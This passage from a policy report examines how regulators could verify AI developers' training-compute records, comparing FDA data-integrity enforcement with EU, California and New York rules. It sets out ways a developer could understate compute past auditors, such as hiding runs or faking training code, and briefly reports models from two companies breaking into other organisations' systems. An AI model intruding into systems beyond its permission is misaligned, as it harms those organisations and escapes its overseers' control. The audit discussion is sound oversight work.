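With only 100 tests it would be 61%, and nobody should think twice about it.

A regulator might look for a similar pattern in compute totals. Suppose twelve models have declared totals close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and all twelve are below it. If each were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. But developers know the threshold and may legally plan a run to stop short of it. The bunching would be a good reason to examine those twelve records first, but almost no evidence that any of them is false.

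Falsification often came to light through a combination of clues. At Apollo, a failed laboratory test led the investigator to the machine data. At Dabur, the delay and the newness of the book aroused suspicion before the original turned up. These clues came partly from accidents of human behaviour. A compute auditor who works only from uploaded files would have fewer of them, because the auditor could not notice fresh ink or see someone carry a bag past on the way in.

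### The cases nobody found

All these cases were discovered, so we can't tell from them how many firms falsify records without being caught. ECA Academy thinks the number of unreported cases of discarded documents is certainly higher, which seems a reasonable assumption, but it gives no estimate.

The cases probably also make falsification look clumsier than it is, because careless firms are easier to catch. Suppose 100 firms falsify records, 60 carelessly and 40 with care. If inspections catch half of the careless firms and one in twenty of the careful ones, FDA will find 30 careless firms and 2 careful ones. Careful firms would then be 40% of the falsifiers but only about 6% of the cases on file. A regulator that designed its checks around those 32 cases would mostly get better at catching careless firms, for example by searching bins for discarded records.

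The number of cases found also depends on where inspectors look. RAPS's *FDA warns four firms in India and Germany* notes that FDA moved in May 2025 to make more unannounced inspections of foreign plants. If warning letters to foreign firms become more common after that, part of the increase may be due to better detection. Once investigators started opening the data in control panels, they could find false production entries that earlier inspections would have missed.

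The evidence can be incomplete even within a single plant. At Fareva, a vendor had deleted all the stored electronic data while calibrating particle counters, and the firm had no backup. Investigators could count the failing readings that survived, but no one can tell whether the calibration erased none or hundreds more. AI developers that rent their chips could have the same problem if a cloud provider wipes the machines' logs when the contract ends.

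One statistical method offers a rough estimate of what goes unseen. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose staff reports uncover 12 false run records across the industry, a separate comparison of logs uncovers 20, and 4 appear in both groups. If the two routes are independent, the estimated number of false records is

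12 × 20 / 4 = 60.

The two routes together found 28, so about 32 would remain undiscovered.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because reviewers tend to compare logs most closely where somebody has already complained. If that raised the overlap from 4 records to 10, the estimate would fall to 24, and the regulator would think it had found nearly everything. The method also can't count records that have no chance of turning up in either source. The estimate of 60 would leave out a run on an undisclosed cluster if the three people who knew about it all kept quiet.

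## Testing a training record against independent evidence

The investigator at Apollo found the false entries because the machine had stored its own data. An inspector of training records needs a comparable check, since a developer can produce a record that is internally consistent but wrong. Such checks range from arithmetic on figures the developer has already supplied to repeating part of the training on other chips.

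Erben and colleagues distinguish underreporting a declared run's compute from not declaring the run at all. Most available checks can catch underreported compute but not an undeclared run.

### Comparing the developer's two estimates

A regulator can start by comparing the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for the same run. Erben and colleagues consider a gap of more than tenfold implausible and would treat it as evidence of non-compliance. Estimates made in good faith can differ by up to a factor of two, so a gap between twofold and tenfold would presumably lead the regulator to ask for the inputs to the estimates.

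This test detects only large discrepancies. For run 2026-0417, the parameters and tokens give 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and all 7.60 million logged GPU-hours at 40% utilisation give 1.08 × 10^25, a ratio of 1.2. If the logs also covered a hidden run of the same size, the ratio would still be only 2.2. A tenfold limit would catch a developer that entered GPU-days as GPU-hours, but not one trying to stay just below the threshold.

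Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting. The developer supplies the inputs to both formulas, so it can choose false ones that agree. Suppose it reports 1.3 × 10^13 tokens for run 2026-0417 instead of 1.5 × 10^13. The architecture-based estimate falls to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer also reports a utilisation of 34.7% instead of 40%, the hardware-based estimate for the run's 6.32 million GPU-hours falls to the same figure. The estimates match, and 34.7% is an ordinary utilisation for a large model. To catch this, the inspector needs at least one input from someone other than the developer.

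### Bills, electricity and chip counts

When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the company logs the usage for billing, which creates a second set of records. The cloud company wants payment for every hour, so it has no reason to leave any out. Its records also give a rough idea of what the customer was doing. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks, it was probably training a large model.

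Billing data set an upper limit on compute. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 7.60 million GPU-hours can produce at most 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At the usual utilisation of 20–60%, they produce between 5.4 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25, so the invoice alone isn't enough to tell whether run 2026-0417 crossed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Billing data could still show that a smaller developer stayed below the threshold. Reaching it takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours in 16-bit format, or half that in 8-bit, so a developer that bought only 1 million hours from all its suppliers can't have crossed it.

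Cloud companies could narrow the range by measuring data traffic between chips, but Erben and colleagues note that this gives only an upper limit. They add that the method could fail if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or if the developer splits its work among several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need another government's help to demand records. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for data as proof of compliance. A dishonest developer would presumably ask only the company that hosted the runs it had declared.

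Electricity figures are harder for a developer to falsify if they come from the utility. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.2 kW, the 7.60 million GPU-hours logged for run 2026-0417 take about 9.1 GWh. The unexplained 0.40 million hours account for 0.48 GWh of that, but a 10% error in the assumed 1.2 kW would change the estimate by 0.9 GWh, nearly twice as much.

A meter would be much more useful if it covered only one job. The generator's 562,000 GPU-hours take 0.67 GWh of electricity. If the developer cut the entry to 140,000 hours, the record would account for only 0.17 GWh, and any meter would detect the fourfold difference.

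Electricity measurements have a more basic weakness. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), there is no simple way to work out from outside how fast a chip is calculating, because its utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work and the software. This working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, had not been through formal peer review when it was released.

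Regulators could also map large clusters from company announcements, chip sellers' reports and satellite images. They could use the map to decide which companies to inspect, but would learn very little from it about any one model. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which can perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours at 40% utilisation.

The map would also have to include fairly small clusters. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second. The 10,000 chips used for run 2026-0417 have a tenth of that capacity but can still perform 10^25 FLOP in a month.

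### Testing the finished model

An assay measures how much active substance a tablet contains. It doesn't show how long the operator ran the blender or whether the firm had already thrown away three failing batches.

Performance tests are the nearest equivalent to an assay for AI models. Researchers have found that a language model's loss on unseen text falls smoothly as developers use more compute, data and parameters. Erben and colleagues suggest using a model's performance to estimate how much compute its developer used. The regulator could do this without access to trade secrets, and could spot-check models whose declared compute is well below the threshold.

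The method is too imprecise for a close case. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, the difference of about 6% between the invented lineage's two totals, 9.8 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, would change the loss by only 0.3%. A slightly better dataset could easily have a larger effect. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may also perform as if it had used far more training compute than it did. Surprisingly good performance is a reason to ask for the training record, but it doesn't show that the record is false.

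### Rerunning a sample of the training

An inspector can test the record more directly by repeating some of the training. She loads a saved checkpoint, trains it on the data the record lists for the next stretch, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If the developer used different data, or took the second checkpoint from another run, her result should differ from that checkpoint by more than the small variation between chips. Researchers call this proof of learning because they first proposed it as a way for developers to prove a model was theirs.

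Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector has to sample. Suppose a run lasts 771 hours, the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, and 5% of the hourly segments are false. One segment chosen at random has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that 59 of them all are is

0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%.

So 59 checks have about a 5% chance of missing every false segment, and they repeat 59/771 ≈ 7.7% of the run's compute. For a run the size of 2026-0417, that is roughly 480,000 GPU-hours, or about $1 million at the $2 per hour assumed earlier.

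The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the total number of segments. Run 2026-0417 has 380 two-hour segments, so 59 checks would repeat 15.5% of its compute. Saving checkpoints hourly would halve the compute needed for the audit but double the storage. Under the storage plan suggested earlier, the developer keeps only 32 pairs of consecutive checkpoints after 90 days. If an inspector arrives later and reruns all 32, she still has nearly a one in five chance of missing the false segments.

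A developer near the threshold might falsify far less than 5%. One that reaches 10^25 FLOP could declare 9.8 × 10^24 by hiding 2 × 10^23, or about 17 hours of training at the speed of run 2026-0417. It could do this by training on twice the reported data in 17 of the 771 segments. An inspector who made 59 checks would miss all 17 about a quarter of the time, and would need 124 checks, or 16% of the run's compute, to reduce that chance to 5%.

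### Checking which data the model saw

Cheap tests on every segment could tell the inspector which ones to rerun. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, propose a procedure for this:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a random seed. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.
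2. After training, the developer gives the inspector the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
3. The inspector recalculates the seed, and checks the starting parameters and that the last checkpoint is the released model.
4. For every segment, she takes about 1% of the listed data and measures how well the checkpoints before and after it predict that data.
5. She also measures how far the parameters moved during each segment, and reruns any segment that looks odd.

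The seed stops the developer from inventing a dataset afterwards that leads to the released model. Changing a single item would change the seed, and with it the starting parameters and the order of all the data, so the developer would have to start again.

The fourth step works because a model briefly memorises the data it was just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this as the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on a particular training item. If the loss on unseen text averages 3.20 and the item's loss falls from 3.19 to 3.05 during a segment, the item's memorisation score rises from 0.01 to 0.15. In their experiments the score usually peaked at the checkpoint just after the model was trained on the data and then faded, a rise that does not occur if the model was never trained on the data.

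Researchers tested the procedure on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. When they spliced two training runs together, the parameters jumped at the join, and the second model had not memorized data from the earlier segments. Blending the two models gradually hid the jump, but the memorization test still exposed the splice. The researchers could also detect segments in which as little as 5% of the listed data had been skipped. The memorization effect also appeared in published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters, and it was stronger in the larger ones.

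The new tests cost 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting reruns. For run 2026-0417, this would be about 82,000 GPU-hours.

The memory test is least useful against under-reporting. A developer that wants to understate its compute trains on more data than it lists, and the inspector can't test for text she doesn't have. She has to rely on how far the parameters moved. In the GPT-2 experiments, this distance was visibly larger when a segment included 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more of a different kind. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which may be all a developer near the threshold needs. A developer might also hide the extra movement by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

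The procedure does not work for reinforcement learning either, because nobody can hash in advance the text that a model will write during training.

### When honest reruns disagree

Rerunning the same training can produce different parameters even when the developer's record is honest, because computers round after each calculation and the order of a sum can therefore change its result. If a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, the total stays at 1.00. If it first adds 0.004 to 0.004 and then adds 1.00, it gets 1.01. Different types of chip add numbers in different orders, and the differences grow over thousands of updates. An inspector therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer can exploit.

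*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make an auditor's rerun match the original training run exactly. The developer trains with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each intermediate calculation. If one chip gets 2.4361 and another 2.4362, both round to 2.44. But 2.4449 and 2.4451 round to 2.44 and 2.45, so the developer logs which way it rounded whenever a value is close to a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

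The method is "optimistic" because everyone accepts the developer's result until an auditor challenges it. The auditor then repeats the training and compares the hashes of the resulting checkpoints with the developer's. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. With 380 checkpoints, it takes about nine comparisons to find the segment where the runs diverged. A judge would need to rerun only that segment to decide who was right.

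Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 rounding decisions per training step, but the developer has to log far more because it can't predict which ones will need correcting.

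The size of the log would be a major obstacle for a large model. The GPT-2 experiment produced about 20 MB of compressed log for each step of 512 tokens, or roughly 40 KB per token. At that rate, the 1.5 × 10^13 tokens in run 2026-0417 would need nearly 600 PB, more than a thousand times the space needed for all 380 checkpoints. A larger model would probably log more per token. Rerunning only a sample of segments would not shrink the log, because the developer would not know which segments the inspector would choose and would have to log them all.

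The method was also meant for a different customer, a small company that pays someone else to train a model and wants to be able to challenge the result. Srivastava and colleagues left multi-chip training to future work, and all frontier models are trained across many chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid both the rerun and the need to trust an auditor with secret data. The developer would produce a mathematical proof that it had carried out the training correctly, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the data or parameters. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a system published in 2024 took 22 minutes to process one batch of 16 images for a model with 10 million parameters. Run 2026-0417 made about 940,000 updates, which would take 39 years at 22 minutes each. Each update also used a much larger batch, of 16 million tokens.

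The other demonstrations are small too. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, so run 2026-0417 is 1.4 million times larger. The 1.3% overhead is a share of the training compute, so it might stay the same at that scale, but nobody knows whether the tests would be as accurate.

### False code and padded workloads

Baker and colleagues considered agreements between states that might go to great lengths to cheat, and identified ways to fool an inspector that the earlier experiments had not tested. For example, a developer could cheat in its code even if its data and checkpoints look sound. A program that appears to train the model might instead load finished parameters hidden in the data file. An inspector who reran it would get exactly the right checkpoint, although no training had taken place.

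The inspector would therefore have to examine the code as well. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that it is structured like ordinary training code. She could also replace the developer's code for calculating parameter updates with her own and see whether the result changed.

A developer could also claim to have done more work than it did. To account for 0.40 million GPU-hours used for a hidden run, it could run an evaluation once and declare it ten times. Baker and colleagues propose looking for near-duplicates and limiting how many a developer may claim. They think it would be harder to detect useless calculations that a developer adds to its code but never runs.

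They suggest other tests that would make a false record harder to construct, such as checking intermediate results within a calculation. But they acknowledge that it is unclear which combination would be enough, and that engineers had not yet built or stress-tested much of the technology at the time. A simpler set of tests might be enough for an EU regulator checking a company, since a company has fewer resources than a state and more employees who can leave.

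### Runs that the record leaves out

The sampling calculation assumes that the false segments are among the 771 in the record. If the developer leaves out an entire run, the inspector can't sample any of its segments. The inspector could rerun every recorded segment, get a perfect match each time, and still have the wrong total.

The links between runs would reveal some omissions. In the invented lineage, the result depends on which of the three runs is missing:

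| Run left out | Remaining total (FLOP) | Could the other records reveal the omission? |
|---|---|---|
| 417, pre-training | 1.4 × 10^24 | Yes. Run 530 starts from trained parameters that no record explains. |
| 502, synthetic text | 9.6 × 10^24 | Not by rerunning. The text looks like any other data file. |
| 530, post-training | 9.8 × 10^24 | Yes. The last recorded checkpoint is not the released model. |

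The generator is therefore the easiest run to leave out, and omitting it is enough to bring the total below the threshold. To find it, the inspector would have to ask where the training data came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer trace a random sample of its data to a public dataset, an outside supplier or the program that generated it. Because run 530 trained only on synthetic text, even a small sample should lead to the generator, unless a supplier lies. The inspector could then rerun some of the prompts to confirm that the generator wrote the text. Neither step would show how much text the developer had rejected.

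Tracing data can't reveal a separate model that the developer never declared, so the inspector has to start from the chips to find one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that a chip's built-in software occasionally pause at a random moment, save a copy of the part of the model in its memory, and store a hash of that copy where the developer can't change it. An inspector would later choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer for the training record that explains each one. If the run is not in the register, the developer has no genuine record to show. Shavit notes that the same method could work for chips that only generate text, so it might also reveal an undeclared text generator.

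The number of inspections is manageable for a single company. Take a company with 100,000 H100s that uses them for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Shavit's calculation assumes that the chips work at their full peak, so the run takes up only 3.8% of their capacity over 30 days. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the run. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, the inspector needs

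ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.036) ≈ 63

chips every 30 days, or about 770 a year. Searching a worldwide stock of ten million chips for the same run would take about 77,000 inspections a year.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. A copy saved before a run reaches the legal limit is not incriminating, because the developer might have stopped there. The calculation therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit. Shavit fixes this by halving the limit used in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

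The larger problem is that the system doesn't exist. Chips would need new built-in software, and many already in use lack the security features to support it. The saved copies would also be useless without a reliable way to match them to training records, a problem Shavit left open. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges for methods that rely on the chip.

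They also describe a way to look for undeclared runs on existing chips. The inspector counts the hours the chips were active and subtracts the hours the declared work should have taken. To prevent a developer from exaggerating those hours, she assumes the work ran very efficiently. At 50% utilisation, run 2026-0417 should have taken 5.06 million GPU-hours, so the developer would have to explain the other 2.54 million of the 7.60 million logged. At the measured 40%, the developer would have to explain only 1.28 million. The stricter assumption makes it harder to hide a run, but an honest developer with inefficient software has to account for a further 1.26 million hours.

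Both methods depend on a complete list of chips. Shavit would compile it by tracking each chip from the factory to its owner. This seemed feasible in 2023 because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. The EU could not do this alone because nearly all those plants are elsewhere.

For a training run on chips that no regulator knows about, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which need no new technology. They could not say how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal those people are.

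## Inspection powers, penalties and costs

An inspector needs a legal right to rerun two hours of training or read the hashes on 63 chips, and the developer needs a reason to keep honest records before anyone asks for them. US drug law gives inspectors such a right and gives drug makers such a reason.

### When a sound drug is illegal

FDA can treat a drug as adulterated even if it tests well, as it did in April 2026 with the products of Ava Inc., an Illinois manufacturer. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026), an analyst tested a sample for an impurity, got a result within specification, then tested again and got a better one. Ava reported the better result, and its notebook didn't show how the analyst had prepared the first sample. FDA objected to the unofficial test itself because a laboratory could hide a failing result the same way, as Ava's had in another test.

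Under a compute rule of this kind, a developer that really used 8 × 10^24 FLOP but can't account for 0.40 million GPU-hours would be in breach, even though its model is well below the threshold. This could punish developers that are merely disorganised, so the penalty would need to depend on how much compute is unaccounted for and why.

The EU has a limited version of the rule. Annex XI of the AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to document the computational resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, and the training time. Failing to document them is a breach, whatever the true figures are. But the annex doesn't require a record of each run, so one figure with a short explanation might satisfy it.

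### The right to enter, read and copy

Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives FDA its inspection powers. As printed in GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the section lets inspectors enter a drug plant at reasonable times after showing credentials and a written notice. They may examine records, files, papers, processes and controls that bear on whether a drug is adulterated. FDA says this includes electronic messages that support CGMP activities, such as an email authorising the release of a batch. The equivalent in AI training might be a chat message in which a manager approves an extra run.

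Inspectors rarely need a court warrant. In fiscal 1988, FDA carried out more than 20,000 inspections and sought warrants in only twelve cases, according to Fleder, then a Justice Department official. Those figures are old, but firms now have a stronger reason to cooperate. Refusing entry, or refusing to let inspectors copy required records, is an offence. Since 2012, delaying or limiting an inspection has also been enough to make a drug legally adulterated, a rule that has been applied to Tentamus.

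FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) gives examples of delay, such as leaving an investigator in a conference room without documents for an unreasonable time. The agency accepts reasonable explanations, including that the requested records are very large or need translation. An AI developer could reasonably say that it needs several days to retrieve 530 TB of checkpoints from an archive, but the same delay would be hard to justify for a 200 MB training log.

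Section 704 also lets FDA demand records before or instead of an inspection, at the firm's expense. FDA must describe the records it wants and explain why it wants them. Such requests might suit an EU regulator overseeing developers who are mostly in California, although a developer can leave things out of an export, as Dabur did with its logbook. For clinical studies, Section 704 goes further and lets FDA access the electronic systems that hold the data. The equivalent for training records would be a read-only login to the scheduler, so that the auditor can run the search herself.

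Section 704's limits on routine drug inspections would work badly in a compute law, because they exclude financial data, pricing data and most research data. A compute auditor would want the cloud company's invoices and the register of "exploratory" runs, and a developer could argue that the invoices are financial data and the register is research data. The compute law would need to drop the exclusions for financial and research data, perhaps allowing the developer to black out prices but not compute hours.

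### The ladder of sanctions

FDA has a series of increasingly severe measures for a firm whose records it doesn't trust.

| Measure | What happens | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection observations | Investigators list the problems in writing before they leave | The firm can respond before FDA decides what to do |
| Warning letter | FDA publishes the violations and asks for a plan to correct them | FDA may withhold approval of new products from the plant |
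| Import alert | Border staff may detain shipments without testing them | The firm loses the US market until it satisfies FDA |
| Application Integrity Policy | FDA stops reviewing applications that rely on suspect data | The firm must show that its data are reliable |
| Consent decree | A court approves binding terms that the firm and the government have agreed | Production may stop until outside experts approve it |
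| Prosecution | A court can impose fines or prison | Intent to defraud makes the offence a felony |
| Debarment | FDA bars a convicted person or firm from certain drug business | A dishonest manager can't simply move to a competitor |

FDA doesn't always follow this order. Both Apollo and Dabur were already under import alerts when they received their warning letters.

FDA adopted the Application Integrity Policy in 1991, after the generic-drug scandal. The policy reverses the usual assumption that an applicant's data are honest, and it seems especially relevant to compute claims. If a developer were caught falsifying a compute total, a regulator could similarly treat every large model from that developer as above the threshold until an outside auditor had checked the records. This would remove the benefit of lying without taking any product away from users.

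The generic-drug scandal also led to a 1992 law that introduced debarment. Debarment can still apply after a person changes employers, so it may deter an engineering manager more than a fine that her company would pay.

### What the AI Office can ask for

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act allows it to ask a developer for its required documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance. That wording seems broad enough to cover scheduler logs, since a developer's duty to notify the Commission depends on how much compute it used in training. No court has yet tested this reading. The developer remains responsible for a false answer even if its lawyers sent it.

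If those answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, with outside experts if it wishes. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include model weights (the parameters), source code, hosting infrastructure, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

That is broad access, but only to the model. Neither the two articles nor the regulation mentions entering premises, and the regulation doesn't mention training logs. A developer could argue that the cluster where it trained a model two years ago is not the infrastructure that hosts the model today. Article 91 is therefore the more promising route to the original logs, but it leaves the developer to find and send them.

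The regulation lets the Commission order a developer to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This safeguard makes sense for a secret test, but it would also leave an unexplained gap in the audit trail of a compute record. The Commission should state in writing when such a gap began and ended, because a developer might otherwise blame the evaluators for other missing entries.

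The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. The grounds listed in *Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* include intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that answers a request with an edited log is clearly at risk. A false entry that stays inside the company is harder to punish, unless it leads to false documentation or a missed notification.

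The Commission generally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. If the breach is continuing, the period starts when the breach ends. A formal request for information restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, excluding any time the case is before the Court of Justice. A developer's false answer that nobody questions for six years could therefore go unpunished, even though the developer must keep the model's documentation for ten years.

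### How the Commission has used these powers

The Commission's first formal requests to developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models date from 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), or 29 August, according to Mondaq. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to answer. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

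By October the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies to its information requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which noted that a request does not imply a violation. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

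None of these accounts mentions training compute. The most recent is Mätzler's, from 2 December 2026. The Commission may well have asked about training compute privately, but its powers over compute records appear untested in public.

The Commission says it can go further in extreme cases by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and it is building its own test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also order urgent interim measures when there is a risk of serious damage. A false compute total alone would probably not meet that standard.

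Staffing may limit the European Commission's AI Office more than its legal powers do. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). They have to deal with cyberattacks, model evaluations and incident reports as well as any compute records.

### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore has to count its compute to know whether the law applies, but SB 53 doesn't say how to keep the records behind that count. It also doesn't create a routine right of inspection, although the state's attorney general could seek records in an investigation.

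SB 53 penalises certain false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It is unclear whether an understated compute total would count as such a statement. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 1% of that.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law and sets higher fines for repeat violations. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

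| Rules | Are training-compute records required? | Can an outsider inspect the originals? | What is the penalty for a false entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Not applicable; it requires full batch records | Yes, with a right of entry and copying | The drug is adulterated, and prosecution is possible |
| EU AI Act | Total compute and training time | On request, with no express right of entry | A fine if the developer supplies false information |
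| California SB 53 | No express requirement | No routine inspection | Unclear for compute figures |
| New York RAISE Act | No express requirement | No routine inspection | Unclear for compute figures |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal right | No legal penalty |

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which brings it closer to the drug model. How useful these audits are for compute attribution will depend on whether auditors may examine the original logs or must work from the developer's summary.

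Two California bills would have relied on private reviewers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill was mainly about compute records, but a private auditor could check such records if the standards required it.

A government might control such auditors the way the US controls private inspectors of certain medical device manufacturers. Under section 704, FDA accredits these inspectors and periodically reviews their work. They cannot have financial ties to manufacturers, and they must keep records of how clients pay them. The manufacturer can still choose its inspector from FDA's list, so a lenient inspector may attract more clients. The EU avoids this incentive because the Commission appoints the experts itself, after considering any contracts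 they had with developers over at least the previous twelve months.

### Protecting people who report false records

*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the AI Office's several channels for reporting violations. The general complaints tool requires a name and contact details and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. An engineer who knows about a hidden run should use the whistleblower tool, which lets her report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The AI Act also applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation, to reports of violations.

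The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate complaints route for companies that build products on someone else's model. Such a company may need the original developer's compute total to work out its own duties, but it is unlikely to know if a training run is missing from that total.

SB 53 also bans retaliation, but it mainly protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer is the person most likely to notice 1.4 million GPU-hours booked to the wrong project, but might not qualify for this protection.

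In the drug industry, whistleblowers sometimes have a financial incentive as well. Under the False Claims Act, a general US fraud law, an insider can receive 15–30% of the money the government recovers. The former Ranbaxy executive received about $48 million. The Act applies because public health programmes pay for drugs. A false compute total usually doesn't cause the government to pay for anything, so an AI law would have to create its own reward, perhaps a share of the fine.

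### Whether the drug system works

Published estimates of how many warning letters involve data integrity differ widely, largely because analysts define the term differently. The four companies in Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records*, show how much the definition matters:

- If only falsified data count, one of the four letters qualifies. Wizcure Pharmaa had replaced contaminated microbial plates with clean ones.
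- If incomplete records also count, Genzyme Ireland's letter brings the share to 50%.
- Adding a firm that never sent the records FDA requested, Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical, makes it 75%.
- Including poor investigations of batch failures adds Excelvision, and the share reaches 100%.

Four letters from one news article are not a representative sample. A chart that shows the share rising from 25% to 50% could reflect only a change in definition.

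Repeat violations are better evidence that the system has limits. Excelvision, a Fareva subsidiary, had received an earlier warning letter for similar problems. FDA wrote that the company's corrections had been "neither effective nor durable" and that unacceptable drugs had reached the US market as a result. Chemspec and Tentamus had also been caught before. These firms knew FDA was watching them and still didn't fix their records, although some might have behaved even worse without the inspections.

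Foreign plants are harder to supervise. In 2024 FDA usually arrived unannounced for routine inspections of domestic drug plants but gave most foreign plants advance notice, which gave them time to clean up beforehand. Yangzhou told FDA in 2023 that it had not made or shipped drugs for the US in several years. It registered again in 2025, resumed shipments and did not answer requests for records. FDA stopped its products at the border in June 2026.

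FDA could exclude Yangzhou's products without seeing any records. A European regulator would find it much harder to keep out a downloadable model, because the file doesn't pass through customs.

FDA must also consider what happens to patients when it cuts off the supply of a drug. Section 704 requires inspectors to send FDA's shortage specialists their reports on certain plants that make shortage-prone drugs. The agency has sometimes exempted individual drugs from import alerts because patients had no good alternative. Intas, a major supplier of the cancer drug cisplatin, halted production after an inspection found shredded records, and the US ran short of the drug in 2023. A manufacturer that patients depend on may therefore be partly protected from the sanction it deserves.

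The same could happen with an AI model that hospitals and software companies have built into their systems. However, a regulator would rarely need to withdraw a model over a false compute total. It could impose the duties that apply above the threshold, fine the developer and audit its other models while users kept their access.

### Paperwork and the retreat on Part 11

Manufacturers have long complained that the rules make them document things that don't matter, and FDA has partly agreed. After Part 11 came into force in 1997, companies objected that it was expensive and discouraged them from adopting new technology. In 2003 FDA announced that it would interpret Part 11 more narrowly and generally not enforce its specific requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. It also relaxed enforcement for many systems in use before August 1997.

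The audit-trail clause in § 11.10(e), which seems well suited to training logs, was therefore among the provisions that FDA stopped enforcing strictly. Manufacturers still had to meet the record-keeping rules in Part 211, and FDA advised them to decide on further controls, such as audit trails, according to the risk to the product and the record.

An AI regulator could avoid the same retreat by starting with fewer requirements. It would demand secure histories only for records that can change a compute total, such as job registers, utilisation figures and checkpoint hashes, and not for engineers' notes on chart colours. If the rules covered every experiment equally, researchers might move small jobs to machines outside the logging system, leaving the regulator with less information.

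Written procedures can also make a bad practice look official. Ava's procedure for one instrument required analysts to inject a trial sample and leave the result out of the raw data. Staff who followed it were violating CGMP.

### What it would cost a developer

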